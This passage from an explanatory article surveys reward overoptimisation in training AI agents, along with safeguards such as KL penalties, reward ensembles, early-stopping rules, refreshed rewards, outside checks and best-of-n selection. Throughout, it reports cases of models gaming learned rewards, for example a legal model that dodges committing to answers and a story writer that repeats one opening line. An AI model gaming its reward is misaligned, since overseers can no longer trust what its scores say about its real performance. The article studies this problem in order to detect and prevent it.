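In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why training on a wrong reward can still help. They represent each behaviour as a point whose coordinates give how often the agent takes each action in each situation. All possible behaviours form a solid with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in that space. The smaller the angle between the learned reward and the true one, the more they agree.

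As a two-dimensional example, suppose the outage agent can split up to ten turns between checking recent changes and reading logs. Each check is truly worth 3 and each log query 1, but the learned reward assigns them 1 and 2. The angle between the two rewards is 45°. Training moves the agent in the direction that increases the learned reward fastest.

| Stage | Checks | Log queries | Learned reward | True value |
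|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten turns in use | 3.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| End of training | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

While the agent has turns to spare, running more log queries and more checks raises both the learned reward and the true reward. Once it uses all ten turns, it has to give up a check for every extra log query, and the true reward falls. A short test in which the agent still has spare turns would therefore miss the problem.

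The fall is common but not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues randomly paired true and learned rewards in small simulated worlds, varying the angle between the two, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a company's reward would fail.

### Tests on newer models

The closest test on an agent that acts over many turns is still Choudhury's experiment in the household game. He trained the agent against a process reward model that had learned from 10,000 attempts. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, dropping from 82% to 70%.

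More recent studies of single answers find the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. They treated the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter judge as the truth. In one run with a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the writer's Elo rating (a score based on wins in pairwise comparisons) rose to 803 and then fell to 501. When they compared versions of that judge from different stages of its own training, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than a later one with 82.3%. This fits the earlier finding that Shopify-style agreement scores are a poor way to choose a judge.

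The 32-billion-parameter judge is a questionable standard. In one setting, at the point where it rated the writer highest, 94% of the writer's stories began with the same line. The measured fall may therefore understate or overstate how much worse the stories became for a human reader.

*ViCo* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces charts, is a counterexample. Its reward relies on discrete graphs instead of a neural judge. Over 2,000 training steps, twice the usual length, the reward and GPT-4o's independent scores rose together, apart from a slight dip in GPT-4o's scores from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. So the rise and fall still occurs with current methods, but a reward tied closely to the structure of the result can remain reliable over a long training run.

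### Staying close to the original model

The usual safeguard is to subtract a KL-divergence penalty from the reward, so that the agent stays near behaviour the records cover. The penalty also holds back improvements. When Raychev and colleagues varied its strength, the weakest penalty gave a peak rating of 1,122 and the strongest only about 378. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty improved the true score no more than stopping training sooner would have, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

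How far an agent can safely move depends on how much data the reward has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed value:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given request, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers' values. Beyond roughly $K=\log(pM)$, further movement adds risk without any gain that the data can support. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's part of the limit only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

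Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. They selected among finished answers and did not train a model. Their proof also implies that the limit on the gain depends on the number of different answers in the comparisons. By that reasoning, IBM's 819 trajectories support a gain of at most 3.7 standard deviations, however many pairs IBM forms from them. A real reward model can exceed this limit where it generalises correctly to similar trajectories, a possibility the simplified model excludes.

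A small KL divergence does not protect against a rare and very harmful action. If the share of runs with the mass rollback rises from 0.5% to 5%, the divergence is only 0.07, but the average true value falls from 0.57 to 0.32.

The reported KL divergence can also understate how far a model has moved. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that learned to earn reward by not committing to an answer. Between training steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%, while the logged KL divergence reached just 0.007. That figure cannot be the divergence over whole answers, because it would then limit the change in how often the model does anything to about six percentage points, and accuracy fell by almost 17. The log probably gives an average per token, which would add up to about 2 over a 300-token answer, a considerable divergence. A company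 that sets a limit on KL divergence needs to know whether its training program reports it per token or per answer.

Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty for leaving the distribution of the training data, and their robots did even worse. A second network estimated how far a robot had strayed, and the robots exploited that network's errors as well.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Designers can lower the reward only where it is uncertain, instead of limiting all change. They train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose five models score the mass rollback at 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.24. If the program subtracts one standard deviation from the average, the rollback earns −0.24, so the agent does better by naming the right cause, which earns 1.

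*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement between value estimates with disagreement between simulated human raters. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds, and the method also worked in simulated robot control. However, it requires extra models and several ratings for the same behaviour, and it is biased against anything new, including good ideas that no recorded agent tried.

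The method assumes, as Singha acknowledges, that the reward's error grows with the measured uncertainty. This assumption fails when all the models make the same mistake. Five networks trained on Tien and colleagues' feeding records could easily all give a high reward to a spoon behind the head. Choudhury had this problem with his household agent. He trained several reward models on different parts of the data to detect overoptimisation, but all of their scores kept rising.

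### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues turned their geometric explanation into a rule for when to stop. It requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the learned reward $R_1$ and the true one. Training stops as soon as

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

The numerator is the gain in learned reward from one update, and the denominator is how far the agent's behaviour $\eta$ moved in that update. A low ratio is a warning because it means the agent is doing worse on at least one reward within the permitted angle of the learned reward.

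In the ten-turn example, $\theta$ is 45° and the length of $R_1$ is √5, so the threshold is 1.58. Before the agent runs out of turns, it gains 2.24 per unit of movement. Afterwards it gains 0.71, which is below the threshold, so training stops at a true value of 16.7, before it falls to 10. The rule can't lead to the best behaviour, which is to spend all ten turns on checks for a value of 30.

Because the rule guards against the worst case, it often stops too soon. If the learned reward in the example had been exactly right, stopping at 16.7 would have given up a sixth of the possible 20. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

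The rule fails if the designers underestimate the angle. With a limit of 15°, the threshold would be 0.58 and training would continue down to 10. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from experts' judgement of the true reward. Applying the rule also requires the frequency of every action in every situation, which a designer can only approximate from sample runs. This estimate would be very rough for a language model whose situations are long texts, so a company is more likely to stop training when an independent test score starts to fall.

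### Refreshing the reward with new runs

A second round of ranking and retraining would correct the rollback error for the kinds of runs the agent now produces. Once the agent starts reversing everything, the new records are full of mass rollbacks. The engineers rank these runs last, and retraining the reward on those rankings lowers the score it gives them.

Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough estimate of the benefit of refreshing the reward. If designers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and refresh the reward before each, the true score rises by an extra $\beta d\log k$. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $d=4$, the true score rises by 1.2 with a single reward and by 4.0 with four refreshed rewards. This calculation assumes that each new reward is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the calculation, and they expect it to break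 down when the stages become very short.

Choudhury's results fit the idea. In each round, his agent improved and then levelled off, and a reward model trained on 10,000 fresh attempts let it improve again. The first round added 9 percentage points to its success rate, the second 12 and the third only 2. He attributes the third round's smaller gain to the limits of the small model.

The household game scored those 30,000 attempts automatically. A company would need new judgements from engineers or a trusted check each time it refreshed the learned reward, and its agent would have to make a mistake before anyone could label it. Such mistakes are acceptable on a test system but expensive in a live shop. Refreshing the reward also doesn't correct errors in the source of the judgements, such as a judge that accepts unnecessary refusals.

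### Keeping an outcome check outside training

None of these safeguards shows whether the agent is actually getting better. Choudhury noticed that his agent was getting worse only because he also measured its success in the game, and he describes detecting overoptimisation without such a measurement as an open problem.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports that its first training runs scored a store-management agent on individual morning decisions about reordering onions. Those scores rose reliably, but the store's net value over 90 days fell. Suppliers' minimum orders link the products that share a truck, and stock left over from one morning affects the next, so a decision that looked good alone could be costly for the store. The score came from a fixed rule, not a learned model, but a learned reward can be checked against an outside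 measure such as net value in the same way.

The researchers closed this gap by using the whole quarter's result as the reward. This improves the reward, but the quarterly result can no longer serve as an independent check, so the designers need another, such as results in stores the agent has never managed.

An outside check needs enough cases to detect a change in the agent's success rate. With 134 test tasks, the size of one of the household game's test sets, the margin of error for a difference between two success rates is about ten percentage points. A fall from 82% to 70% would barely exceed that margin, and a fall of five points would be within it. Detecting smaller falls takes more cases, which quickly becomes expensive if an engineer has to establish the cause of an outage for each one. Designers who use the check to choose the best of many versions of the agent also start to optimise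 against it, so they should keep some cases for a single final test.

The check can also measure too little. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots whose overall task success rose during training while one kind of failure became more frequent. A company that tracked only the share of outages its agent diagnosed correctly would similarly miss an increase in mass rollbacks.

### Using the reward only to advise

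A company can also leave the agent's parameters unchanged and use the learned reward to choose among actions the agent proposes. This limits the damage because every choice is still an action the original agent proposed. Choosing the best of $n$ proposals makes any kind of action at most $n$ times as frequent. If the agent proposes a mass rollback 0.5% of the time and the reward always scores it highest, the agent carries out a rollback in 2% of cases with four proposals and in 7.7% with 16. Full training on the same reward would raise this to 100%.

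Optimising against a learned reward can still bring substantial gains. After one round of training, Choudhury's agent succeeded in 73.9% of games on its own and in 84.3% when the process reward model was used to pick the best of 16 proposals at every turn. The same selection raised the final agent's success rate only from 88.1% to 91.0%.

The protection weakens as the number of choices grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that merely keeping high-scoring outputs can concentrate a system on its evaluator's mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a learned verifier chose among candidate solutions, and the true score peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. When a program chose by running the solutions instead, the score kept rising and reached 0.83.

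Few companies would generate 2,048 proposals for one decision, but an agent's proposals add up over many turns. If the outage agent chooses among 16 proposals at each of 15 turns, and each proposal has a 0.5% chance of being a mass rollback, at least one of the 240 will be a rollback in about 70% of outages. Without advice, the agent would carry out a rollback in about 7% of outages. IBM's advisory policy is safer in this respect, because wrong advice about which evidence to read does less harm than wrong advice about which changes to reverse.
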